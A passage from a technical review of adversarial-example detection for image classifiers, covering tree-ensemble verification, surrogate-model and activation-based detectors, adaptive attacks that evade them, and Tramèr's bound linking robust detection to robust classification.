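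Gerlach and his coauthors measured how long exact verification takes for forests of 5 to 125 trees, with 3 to 9 tests on the longest path. The time grew very steeply with both numbers, perhaps exponentially. For the models they had tuned for accuracy and robustness, checking a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and forests took about ten times as long as ordinary boosted trees. The data were tables of at most 10,000 records, which are far simpler than photographs.

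Stronger models can be harder to verify. When Kantchelian and his coauthors tried to find the closest adversarial example to one digit that would fool their hardened boosted trees, the solver was still running after a day. Some researchers train ensembles that a program can always verify quickly, but Cascioli and colleagues note that current methods greatly reduce accuracy.

### Flagging unusual combinations of leaves

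A forest can also help to detect attacks on itself. Devos, Perini and their coauthors reasoned that an adversarial example probably reaches a combination of leaves that no training example comes close to, because the attacker has replaced just enough leaves to change the label. Their OC-score counts how many leaves differ between the new example and the most similar training example that has the same predicted label and that the forest classified correctly:

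$$\text{OC-score}(x) = \min_{x_i} \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\,l_m(x) \neq l_m(x_i)\,\big]$$

Here M is the number of trees and l_m(x) is the leaf that x reaches in tree m. In a forest of five trees, an ordinary picture of a wolf might share four leaves with a training picture of a wolf and score 1. An altered picture of a fox that the forest labels "wolf" might share at most one leaf with any of those training pictures and score 4. The system flags every example that scores above a chosen threshold.

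Devos and colleagues prove that adversarial examples have higher scores on average, assuming that these examples reach unusual combinations and that no two tests in the ensemble are identical. Because the theorem is about an average, it gives no guarantee for any single image.

The OC-score was tested against four attacks on random forests. Its AUC for telling adversarial from normal examples was almost 100% on handwritten 2s and 4s, and 98% on two classes of Fashion-MNIST. Flagging the examples the forest was least certain about gave AUCs of 95% and 77%. The difference was largest for attacks that produced high-confidence mistakes. Across all eight data sets, the AUC of the uncertainty check fell from 99% for low-confidence attacks to 76% for high-confidence ones, while that of the OC-score fell only from 98% to 95%. The OC-score was also quick to compute, taking about 0.03 milliseconds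 per handwritten digit with boosted trees.

None of the four attacks was designed to keep the OC-score low. An attacker could do so by choosing a training example with the desired wrong label and requiring the altered image to fall in the same leaf as that example in at least a set number of trees. This adds only one linear inequality to the mixed-integer program, but it may force the attacker to change the image more. In an earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) acknowledge that their detector may inspire new attacks and that choosing a threshold may be difficult in practice.

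## What the classical model is given as input

A useful verifier agrees with the primary network on clean images and disagrees with it on attacked ones. Let a be the share of clean images to which both models give the same label, and s the share of successfully attacked images to which both give the same wrong label. If the system flags every disagreement, then:

$$\text{false alarm rate} = 1 - a \qquad \text{detection rate} = 1 - s$$

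A verifier that picked one of ten classes at random would flag 90% of attacks but also 90% of clean images. An exact copy of the network would never flag an image, whether clean or adversarial.

Where the verifier falls between these extremes depends largely on its input. The forest in Alkhowaiter and colleagues' system takes raw pixels as input, so its answer doesn't depend on the network, but it classifies photographs poorly. It could take the network's activations instead, a variant several researchers have tried. The forest would then be far more accurate, because the network has already done most of the processing needed to recognise the image, but an attack that changes the activations would affect the forest too.

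### Pixels, edges and activations

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models* (Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) compares pixels, hand-made features and activations as inputs. It tests five kinds of classical model: k-nearest neighbours, a decision tree, logistic regression, a support vector machine and naive Bayes, which treats each input number as separate evidence for a class. Each model is a surrogate, meaning that it learns to reproduce the network's predictions rather than the correct labels. If the network always mistakes a certain style of 7 for a 1, a good surrogate does the same and raises no false alarm. This also makes a surrogate less likely to catch the network's ordinary mistakes.

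The hand-made features describe edges. For an MNIST digit, a program divides the image into 49 cells of 4 × 4 pixels and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of 8 directions within each cell, which gives 392 numbers. The activations are the numbers that enter the network's last layer. Feldsar and colleagues compressed them into 16, 32 or 64 weighted sums that keep most of the variation between images, hoping to discard the details that an attack alters.

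They compared the surrogate with the network in three ways. One of these, Prediction Deviation, flags an image when their labels differ, so it is the mismatch test with k = 1. It has no threshold, and its false alarm rate depends entirely on how well the surrogate imitates the network.

Distance Deviation compares the probabilities that the network, F, and the surrogate, S, give to every class c:

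$$d(x) = \sum_c \big|F_c(x) - S_c(x)\big|$$

The result lies between 0 and 2. Suppose the network gives "fox" 0.9 and "wolf" 0.1. If the surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.6. If it gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the distance is 1.4. With a threshold of 1, the system would flag the image only in the second case.

Confidence Drop flags an image when the surrogate's highest probability is below a threshold, even if the surrogate's label matches the network's. With a threshold of 0.7, it would flag the image that the surrogate labeled "fox" with a probability of only 0.6.

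Feldsar and colleagues set the thresholds to flag 5% of clean training images. They also combined surrogates into ensembles, which flag an image if at least n members do. Five surrogates can form 31 groups, and for each type of input the researchers chose the group that did best on a tuning set of attacked images. They tested that group on other images altered by 23 attacks, including 11 universal attacks, which apply one change to many images.

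The table shows the best ensemble for each score, with the input it used. Detection rates cover only attacks that fooled the network.

| Data | Score | Input | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Prediction Deviation | Pixels | 91.4% | 2.5% |
| MNIST | Distance Deviation | Pixels | 92.0% | 4.8% |
| MNIST | Confidence Drop | Activations | 89.1% | 4.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Prediction Deviation | Pixels | 88.9% | 6.5% |
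| Fashion-MNIST | Distance Deviation | Activations | 97.9% | 5.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Confidence Drop | Activations | 97.8% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Prediction Deviation | Activations | 75.5% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance Deviation | Activations | 87.9% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence Drop | Activations | 82.3% | 7.3% |

On Fashion-MNIST, Prediction Deviation worked best with pixels as input, followed by edges. Most surrogates did notably worse with activations, even though activations let them imitate the network most accurately. This would make sense if those surrogates also imitated the network's response to attacks.

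Confidence Drop showed the opposite pattern and worked well only when the surrogate was given activations. A surrogate given pixels probably has low confidence on many clean images too, so its low confidence is weak evidence of an attack.

CIFAR-10, the only one of the three collections in colour, has no results for pixels or edges. These inputs are independent of the neural classifier, but surrogates trained on them were too inaccurate to use. Alkhowaiter and colleagues dealt with similarly low accuracy on CIFAR-100 by using a forest that listed 22 classes.

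### When the surrogate repeats the mistake

The CIFAR-10 results for individual attacks show how much the surrogates share the network's weakness. These are the detection rates for four of the attacks:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Prediction Deviation | Distance Deviation | Confidence Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 83.6% | 68.5% | 53.5% |
| DeepFool | 83.0% | 68.4% | 57.3% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 56.2% | 100% | 100% |
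| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 19.9% | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 0.2, the surrogates gave the same wrong label as the network for four fifths of the PGD images. Distance Deviation and Confidence Drop still detected every one, which suggests that the surrogates often gave the wrong label with unusually low confidence. This inference is not certain because the three ensembles contained different surrogates.

The PGD budgets ranged from 0.1 to 0.3, about three to ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR images. Changes of this size probably push the activations far outside their normal range, which makes the attacks easy to detect. The perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how well detection works on attacks that a person would overlook. Distance Deviation and Confidence Drop missed about a third to a half of the images from the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which make smaller changes.

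Feldsar and colleagues recommend combining Prediction Deviation with Confidence Drop because each catches attacks that the other misses. On CIFAR-10, the combination caught at least 83% of the images in every row of the table, with a false alarm rate of 4.7%. The paper gives the overall detection rate as 98.26%, but this is probably a misprint for 93.26%, which is the average over the seven kinds of attack and is consistent with the paper's other summary scores.

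These results also depend on knowing the attacks in advance, because the researchers chose each ensemble using examples from every attack. When they used examples from only FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner or JSMA (which changes a small number of selected pixels), the CIFAR-10 detectors had trouble with PGD examples. Alkhowaiter and colleagues' procedure for choosing k also needs attack examples.

### An attacker with copies of the surrogates

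Feldsar and colleagues also tried a grey-box adaptive attack. The attacker has the full primary network and knows which surrogates the defender uses and how the defender trained them, but lacks the trained surrogates and the original training data. The attacker therefore trains copies of the surrogates on similar data, using EMNIST (handwritten characters) in place of MNIST and STL-10 (photographs) in place of CIFAR-10.

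Decision trees and k-nearest neighbours have no useful gradient, so the researchers used particle swarm optimisation. This method moves a group of candidate images around the space of possible changes, guided by the best ones found so far. Candidates score higher for lowering the network's confidence in the true class and for coming closer to passing the copied detector. The search stops when an image fools the network and passes the copied detector. The researchers then tested the image on the real detector, using about 100 images per data set.

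| Score | Detection rate, MNIST | Detection rate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction Deviation | 74.3% | 69.3% |
| Distance Deviation | 16.8% | 51.5% |
| Confidence Drop | 89.1% | 72.3% |

Distance Deviation did worst because its thresholds were high, averaging 0.85 on MNIST and 0.71 on CIFAR-10. An image could stay below the threshold even when the surrogate and the network chose different classes. Prediction Deviation would have caught 80% of the MNIST images made to evade Distance Deviation, although an attacker who expected this second check could have kept searching.

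Confidence Drop's high score on MNIST may partly reflect a failed search. The attack used 10,000 queries per image on average, compared with 51 when attacking the network alone. An average so close to a round number suggests that most searches reached a limit before finding an image that passed even the copy of the detector. The successful searches stopped as soon as an image passed the copy, leaving no margin for differences between the copy and the real detector. These rates would therefore probably be lower against a more persistent attacker.

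### Choosing a layer for the forest

A random forest can take the activations from any of a network's layers as input. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaces a network's last layers with a forest. The goal was a more robust classifier rather than a verifier, but the experiments show how often a forest makes the same mistakes as the network when given activations from different layers.

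They chose the layer by measuring how much an attack disturbs each one. For each image, they compared the activations of the clean version, aᵢ, with those of the attacked version, ãᵢ, at layer k, and averaged the relative change over M images:

$$D_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\lVert a_i^{(k)} - \tilde a_i^{(k)} \rVert_2}{\lVert a_i^{(k)} \rVert_2}$$

AlexNet, a fairly small image network, gave these values under the Carlini-Wagner attack:

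| Layer | Relative change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.62 |

An attack hardly changes the pixels, but the disturbance grows as it passes through the network. It grows most between layers 5 and 6, so Ding and colleagues kept the first five layers and used the output of the fifth as the forest's input. This gives the forest learned features from before the attack has had most of its effect. In VGG-16, a deeper network, the growth is spread over several layers, and they chose the eighth after weighing accuracy against resistance to attacks.

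They then made adversarial examples for the original network and gave them to the hybrid of network and forest. The results on CIFAR-10, for the largest forests they tried, were:

| Network | Input to the forest | Accuracy on clean images | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No forest | 83.4% | – |
| AlexNet | Penultimate layer | 83.3% | 36.9% |
| AlexNet | Chosen layer | 82.7% | 4.8% |
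| VGG-16 | No forest | 93.5% | – |
| VGG-16 | Penultimate layer | 93.6% | 57.3% |
| VGG-16 | Chosen layer | 90.6% | 9.7% |
| VGG-16 | Earlier layer | 84.4% | 5.6% |

The classical model can gain some independence from the neural classifier with little loss of accuracy, but further independence reduces accuracy more. On VGG-16, taking the input from the chosen layer instead of the penultimate one removes about five sixths of the transfer and lowers accuracy by 3 points. Moving to an even earlier layer lowers accuracy by another 6 points and removes only 4 more points of transfer. The paper numbers its layers inconsistently, so the exact position of the earlier layer is unclear.

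Enlarging the forest had opposite effects on transfer at different depths. At AlexNet's chosen layer, going from 10 small trees to 300 large ones raised accuracy from 74.2% to 82.7% and cut transfer from 10.7% to 4.8%. At VGG-16's penultimate layer, the same increase raised transfer from 48.6% to 57.3%. This is likely because a larger forest makes better use of its input, and the penultimate layer's activations already indicate the attacker's class.

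### What the transfer figures mean for a verifier

Ding and colleagues aimed each attack at a particular wrong class and counted a transfer only if the forest also chose that class. If the forest chose a different wrong class, they counted it as having resisted the attack. This overstates how robust the hybrid is as a classifier, but it is the right count for a mismatch test with k = 1, because the test still flags an input when the forest's wrong label differs from the network's.

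As a verifier, a forest at VGG-16's chosen layer would therefore have caught about 90% of these attacks. The network is wrong on 6.5% of clean images and the forest on 9.4%, so the false alarm rate, which is the share of clean images on which they disagree, would be between 2.9% and 15.9%. If Alkhowaiter and colleagues use activations as their forest's input, as they propose, a middle layer looks more promising than the penultimate one, where the forest would have caught only about 43% of the attacks.

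However, these attacks were easy to resist because Ding and colleagues set the margin κ to zero, so each image only just crossed the network's decision boundary. An attacker with access to the network can set a larger margin, which would usually push the activations further towards the wrong class.

The forest gave almost no protection in another test, in which the attacker trains a substitute network by querying the target and then uses FGSM on the substitute. Any wrong label counted as a success:

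| Target on CIFAR-10 | ε | Success against the network | Success against the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.03 | 19.2% | 19.8% |
| AlexNet | 0.1 | 47.2% | 44.9% |
| VGG-16 | 0.03 | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 70.3% | 69.7% |

The substitutes classified fewer than half of the test images correctly, yet their adversarial examples worked about equally well on both versions of the target. So the low transfer in the earlier test doesn't extend to every attack. A verifier might still catch these attacks, because the network and the forest may have given different wrong labels.

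Ding and colleagues also report that a direct Carlini-Wagner attack on the hybrid never succeeded. That attack needs a gradient, so its failure is only weak evidence that no close adversarial examples exist. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's final label, found examples for the VGG-16 hybrid at an average L2 distance of 5.74, compared with 5.66 for the original network. On MNIST, the hybrid was easier to fool, with an average distance of 11.1 compared with 16.6 for the original network. The researchers limited this attack to 100 steps, so closer examples probably exist for both models.

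When a forest replaced only AlexNet's last few layers, training it on Carlini-Wagner adversarial examples reduced the transfer rate from 32.8% to 16.2%. But this training may make the forest specialised in that attack.

### Reading the outputs of two networks

A classical model can also compare the outputs of two networks without taking the image as input. Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, trained two networks of different designs on the same task. For CIFAR-10 they used VGG16 and ResNet50, which had accuracies of 92.5% and 92.0%. A kernel support vector machine took the ten class probabilities from each network as input and classified the image as clean or attacked.

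The independence here comes from the differences between the networks. The support vector machine learns which combinations of outputs suggest an adversarial example, so it can treat a disagreement between "cat" and "dog" as weaker evidence than one between "cat" and "ship". A plain mismatch test with k = 1 treats both disagreements the same.

This detector needs attacked images for training, unlike a verifier trained only on clean photographs. Monteiro and colleagues attacked about half of their 10,000 training images. For each attack, they chose one of the two networks at random and increased the alteration until that network misclassified the image.

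The detector classified 91% to 93% of images correctly for the four gradient attacks on each data set. For DeepFool on CIFAR-10, its detection rate and accuracy were both 91%, which implies a false alarm rate of about 9%. It also detected attacks that weren't in its training data. A detector trained only on DeepFool images from CIFAR-10 classified at least 91% of images correctly when tested on FGSM, its iterated version, JSMA, blur and two kinds of noise. Training on crude alterations worked less well, and a detector trained on blurred images was right only 67% of the time with DeepFool.

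This is hard to reconcile with the near-complete transfer between networks that Alkhowaiter and colleagues reported for similar designs. If an attack on ResNet50 usually gave VGG16 the same wrong label, their outputs would reveal little about whether an image was adversarial. One likely reason is that Monteiro and colleagues stopped altering an image as soon as one network misclassified it, and such small changes transfer less often.

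Stopping so early may also have made detection easier, regardless of the second network. When an image has only just crossed a boundary, the attacked network usually gives two classes similar probabilities, and the support vector machine can detect this from those probabilities alone. The paper doesn't compare the detector with one that uses a single network's probabilities, so it is unclear how much the second network contributes. It also doesn't test a single alteration aimed at both networks.

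### Detectors that look for unusual activations

Other classical detectors check whether the activations look normal, without predicting a label of their own. Their input comes entirely from the network under attack, so they depend on the attack leaving traces in the activations as it changes the image's predicted class.

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, looked for such traces in the convolutional layers. Each filter responds to a small pattern, such as an edge, and produces a map of where the pattern occurs. They summarised each map by its smallest and largest values, its quartiles, and a measure of how far it departs from the maps of normal images, then gave these summaries to a support vector machine.

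They arranged several support vector machines in a cascade, one for each layer. If the machine for the first layer is confident that an image is normal, the system accepts the image immediately. Otherwise the image goes on to the next layer's machine, which also receives the earlier summaries. An image that no machine accepts counts as adversarial. If stage i passes on a share tᵢ of the adversarial images that reach it and a share fᵢ of the normal ones, the rates for the whole cascade of K stages are:

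$$\text{detection rate} = \prod_{i=1}^{K} t_i \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \prod_{i=1}^{K} f_i$$

For AlexNet, Li and Li set each stage to keep 97% of the adversarial images it receives, so about 86% (0.97⁵) remain after five stages. If each stage also kept half of the normal images, only about 3% of those would remain. The cascade combines several weak detectors into a stronger one, but each added stage misses a few more adversarial images.

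On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best single layer of AlexNet gave 79% accuracy, and the cascade reached 83.4%, with an AUC of 90.7%. On VGG-16, the cascade was 90.7% accurate. The cascade was trained on one kind of attack, which searches for a small change that produces a chosen label. The AlexNet version was also 97.3% accurate on images generated by an evolutionary algorithm, which were not in its training data. This was an easy test because those images don't look like photographs.

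An earlier version of their detector was more than 99% accurate, but they abandoned it. It used directions in the activations that hardly vary among normal images but along which some adversarial examples had extreme values. Those directions contribute almost nothing to the network's decision, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the extreme values and still fool the network. A detector is harder to evade when it uses features that the attack itself needs to change.

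Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) finds the training images whose activations are closest to the input's at each layer, and checks whether their labels match the network's prediction. An altered image of a fox may have foxes as neighbours in the early layers and wolves in the last ones, while a clean image of a fox usually has foxes throughout. DkNN counts the neighbours whose labels differ from the prediction and compares this count with those for clean images set aside for calibration.

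Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, looks at the distances to the neighbours instead of their labels. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from an image to its k nearest neighbours in a layer, in increasing order, the estimate is:

$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Neighbour distances of 1, 2 and 4 give a value of about 1.4, while distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give about 7.1. A high value means that the neighbours are all at a similar distance, with few close by. Adversarial examples tend to have higher values because they lie outside the region that normal images occupy. A logistic regression uses the values from all layers to determine whether to flag the image.

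The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from an image's activations f(x) to the average for each class, μ_c, and takes the smallest:

$$M(x) = \min_c \; (f(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ describes how activations normally vary within a class. Suppose one activation usually varies by 1 and another by 0.1, independently of each other. A deviation of 0.5 in the first activation adds 0.25 to the total, while the same deviation in the second adds 25. The detector is therefore sensitive to small changes in activations that are normally stable. It too usually combines several layers with a logistic regression trained on attacked images.

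NNIF uses influence functions to estimate how much each training image contributed to a prediction. The most helpful training images are usually also among a clean image's nearest neighbours in the activations, but the two groups match less well for an adversarial example. A logistic regression learns to recognise this difference.

Published scores for these detectors vary widely. For FGSM on CIFAR-100, Alkhowaiter and colleagues report a score of 83.90 for the Mahalanobis detector, while Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025) report 99.86 in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*. This 16-point gap is larger than most of the differences between detectors in either comparison, so the rankings are not reliable. Both papers report exactly 87.23 for NNIF on the same attack, which suggests that at least this figure comes from an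 earlier publication.

### Two rules applied to the same activations

*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) applies the mismatch test within a single network. It removes the network's last layer and stores the average activations of each class, known as the class's centroid. Two rules then find the centroid closest to a new image, each using a different distance measure. If both rules choose the same class, the system reports that class, and otherwise it flags the image.

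One rule uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the centroid c and the image's activations p after scaling each to add up to 1:

$$\text{KL}(c \,\|\, p) = \sum_i c_i \ln\frac{c_i}{p_i}$$

The other rule counts the activations whose difference from the centroid exceeds a set fraction of the average difference, here 0.75. Suppose an image differs from a centroid by 0.03 in each of four activations. The average is 0.03 and the threshold is 0.0225, so the count is 4. If the differences are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, the average is the same but the count is only 1. A few large changes affect the count less than many moderate ones, while the divergence can increase sharply with a single large change. The idea is that an attacker with a limited budget can't satisfy both rules at once.

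Li and Shoukry prove this if the centroids of the true class and the attacker's class differ enough in at least one activation, and the attack changes no activation by more than 3/16 of its original value. The second condition limits changes inside the network, not to pixels. If it held for every activation, the relative change that Ding and colleagues measured could not exceed about 0.19, but they found values of 0.60 to 0.65 in the last layers of their networks. The comparison is rough because KoALA scales its activations differently, but it suggests that the condition can fail even for small changes to the image.

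On CIFAR-10, 3,345 of 5,000 test images met the theorem's conditions under a PGD attack with ε = 2/255, and none of them ended with an undetected wrong label. An operator can't use this guarantee for an individual image, because checking the conditions requires knowing the image's true class.

The strongest results come from an extended version that adds a short code for each class to the activations. Its recall is 97% under the same attack, but this figure includes attacked images that the system still classified correctly. The system flagged 71% of attacked images, so its detection rate is lower than the recall suggests. The result is still good for users, because only about 3% of attacked images received a wrong label without being flagged. The attack's budget was also only 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255.

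The two rules must also agree on clean images, which required retraining the network. Before retraining, the system correctly classified and accepted only 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The extended version reached 87%, compared with 95% for the original network. For the basic version, the paper gives clean accuracies of 74%, 85% and 95% in different places, so its false alarm rate is hard to determine.

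### Comparing a network with one trained on compressed images

Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas train a second copy of the network on compressed images to check the original. JPEG2000 compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, including part of an attacker's alteration. In their CIFAR-10 test, the original network classified 62.7% of FGSM images correctly, and the one trained on compressed images classified 81.6% correctly.

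Their detector compares how the two networks relate an image to every class. Before deployment, it builds a statistical profile of each class from the activations in each network. When a new image arrives, the system makes several copies with random noise and measures how far their activations are from each profile. This gives one list of distances from the ordinary network, V_R, and one from the network for compressed images, V_C. The system flags the image if the lists differ too much:

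$$\lVert V_R - V_C \rVert_2 > T$$

Building the profiles requires no attacked images. The design detected 97.3% to 100% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 across seven attacks, including PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

The false alarm rate is less certain. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas set the threshold T high enough for every clean image to pass, and they appear to have evaluated the system on the same images. If so, the false alarm rate of zero follows from the choice of threshold and doesn't show how often the system would flag new clean images. They also chose a separate threshold for each data set while looking at the detection results. Setting the threshold on one group of clean images and measuring false alarms on another would give a fairer estimate.

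## Attackers who know about the verifier

A detector that catches existing attacks may miss one that someone designs after learning how the detector works. Researchers therefore judge a defence by adaptive attacks. Against the mismatch test, the attacker needs an altered image x′ that meets three conditions:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') \neq y, \qquad f(x') \in R_k(x')$$

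To evade the verifier, an attacker must keep the change within the budget, make the network mislabel the image, and ensure that the forest's top-k list contains that wrong label. The four attacks that Alkhowaiter and colleagues used were not designed to account for the forest, so they pass the check only by chance.

### Wrong labels that the test accepts

Alkhowaiter and colleagues' rule helps an attacker because it always accepts some wrong labels when k is greater than 1. Their paper does not make this argument, but it follows from the rule. With k = 22, the test accepts any of the 22 classes, out of 100, that the forest lists for an image. At most one of them is the true class, so at least 21 wrong labels always pass. With k = 1, a wrong label passes whenever the forest's first choice is wrong.

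Now suppose that small changes to an image never alter the forest's list. The wrong labels on the list then stay there throughout the attack. The attacker can run the forest, or a copy of it, on the clean photograph, choose a wrong label c from the list, and attack only the network. PGD needs one adjustment, which is to lower the loss for c instead of raising the loss for the true label:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, c))\big)$$

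In the stop-sign example, the forest lists "stop", "roundabout" and "no entry". The attacker gets the network to output "no entry", which the forest still lists, so the system reports it as a verified label. The forest's stability makes the attack simpler, because the attacker doesn't need to influence the forest or compute a gradient for it.

Aldahdooh and colleagues note that such targeted attacks need larger changes and succeed less often than attacks for which any wrong class will do. But an attacker with 21 acceptable targets can pick the easiest, and targeted attacks usually succeed against undefended networks. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) assigned each image a target class in advance and reached it in at least 96.4% of attempts, on data sets with ten classes.

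Stability alone therefore does not make the system secure, but it does help when k = 1 and the forest's first choice is correct. If no change within the budget can alter that choice, the test accepts only the true label, and no attack on that image can succeed. Images that the forest misclassifies do not get this protection. They make up at least 23% of CIFAR-100 photographs, and probably many more, since even the forest's top 22 choices omit the true class for 23%.

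The argument doesn't show how many attacks would succeed within a given budget. That depends on how much an image must be changed before the network assigns it to one of the wrong classes on the list, which Alkhowaiter and colleagues did not measure. A researcher could measure the success rate by running targeted PGD towards each wrong label on the list and counting the photographs for which at least one run succeeds.

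When k = 1 and the forest is right, the attacker must also change the forest's answer, using methods that attack trees directly. The same small change must make both models give the same wrong label. This is harder, and the 2023 experiments provide little evidence of how hard it is.

### Ten detectors that failed

Adaptive attacks defeated many early detectors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than claimed even when the attacker didn't know about them, because the original tests had used weak attacks. When the attacker knew the detector fully, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two were effective only on simple data sets.

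Their main tool was a way to turn the network and the detector into one model. Let Z be the network's scores for its N classes and D the detector's score, which is positive if it considers the image adversarial. The combined model has one extra class:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z(x)_i & \text{if } i \le N \\ (D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z(x)_j & \text{if } i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the network's highest score is 8. If D is 0.5, the extra class scores 12, so the combined model labels the image "adversarial". If D is −0.25, the extra class scores 6, so the combined model keeps the network's own label. An image that the combined model assigns to the attacker's chosen class therefore fools the network and passes the detector. The attacker can search for such an image by running an ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on the combined model.

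This method beat one detector on every MNIST digit tried, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. On CIFAR-10, it beat a detector that examines the network's inner layers. The average change rose from 0.169 to 0.227, still too small to see.

Two of the ten detectors used classical or near-classical models. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt Li and Li's cascade of support vector machines for CIFAR-10 and trained it on the Carlini-Wagner attack. The first stage caught 56% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 40%, and the whole cascade flagged 98% of clean images, so an adaptive attack was unnecessary.

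The other detector measured how close an image's activations lie to those of training images with the same label, which Carlini and Wagner compare to k-nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-10, it rated 80% of the adversarial examples as more normal than the original images. It worked better on MNIST, where an adaptive attack had to increase the average change from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice.

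Carlini and Wagner also concluded that detectors working directly on pixel values were too simple to succeed. Those detectors looked for signs of tampering, whereas the mismatch test uses the forest to predict which classes an image might belong to, so the conclusion doesn't directly apply to it. Their advice on testing still applies, though. They recommend using strong iterative attacks, showing that attacks designed to evade the detector fail, and reporting the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%. Alkhowaiter and colleagues followed only the first recommendation.

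Later researchers tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen such defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that an adaptive attack always needs careful tuning to the defence.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

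The combined model needs a detector with a gradient, and a random forest has none. The lack of a gradient can make a forest look more secure than it is. Researchers use the term gradient masking when a defence stops gradient attacks from finding adversarial examples that still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on this effect, and attacks designed to get around it could circumvent them.

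The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways in which a defence can hide its gradient. Part of the calculation may have no usable gradient, as in a forest, the defence may add randomness, or a long chain of calculations may make the gradient vanish or explode. Kantchelian and colleagues used an exact attack that needs no gradient and found that forests were easier to fool than an undefended network.

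A common warning sign is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so this failure suggests that the white-box attack missed adversarial examples that exist. The absence of warning signs doesn't prove that a defence is sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers had begun to treat five such signs as a sufficient test, although the signs don't cover every case.

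An attacker can still use the network's gradient when the mismatch test is in place. If the list of accepted labels is long, that gradient and the list are enough for an attack. The forest has no gradient, but this hinders the attacker only when they have to change the list.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier detection can be than correct classification, even though a detector doesn't have to recover the true label. In the paper, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version altered by up to ε.

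From any such detector, one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at half the distance. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved a photograph x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Whatever image x* the search finds, its distance from the original is limited:

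$$d(x, x^*) \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x^*) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The detector is robust at distance ε, so its label for x* must be correct. The same reasoning explains why an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

The search could take impossibly long, which makes the classifier impractical. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. A claim of very robust detection should therefore be as surprising as a claim of equally robust classification at half the distance.

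He applied this check to 14 published detectors. Many papers gave only false alarm and detection rates, so he calculated a lower limit on accuracy by subtracting the network's error rate, the false alarm rate and the share of missed attacks from 100%. For 12 of the 14, the claims implied classifiers far better than any known in 2021. Four of them are LID, the Mahalanobis detector, NIC and feature squeezing:

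| Detector | Data | Budget | Accuracy implied by the claim | State-of-the-art classifier at half the budget, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the papers tested a few fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered all attacks.

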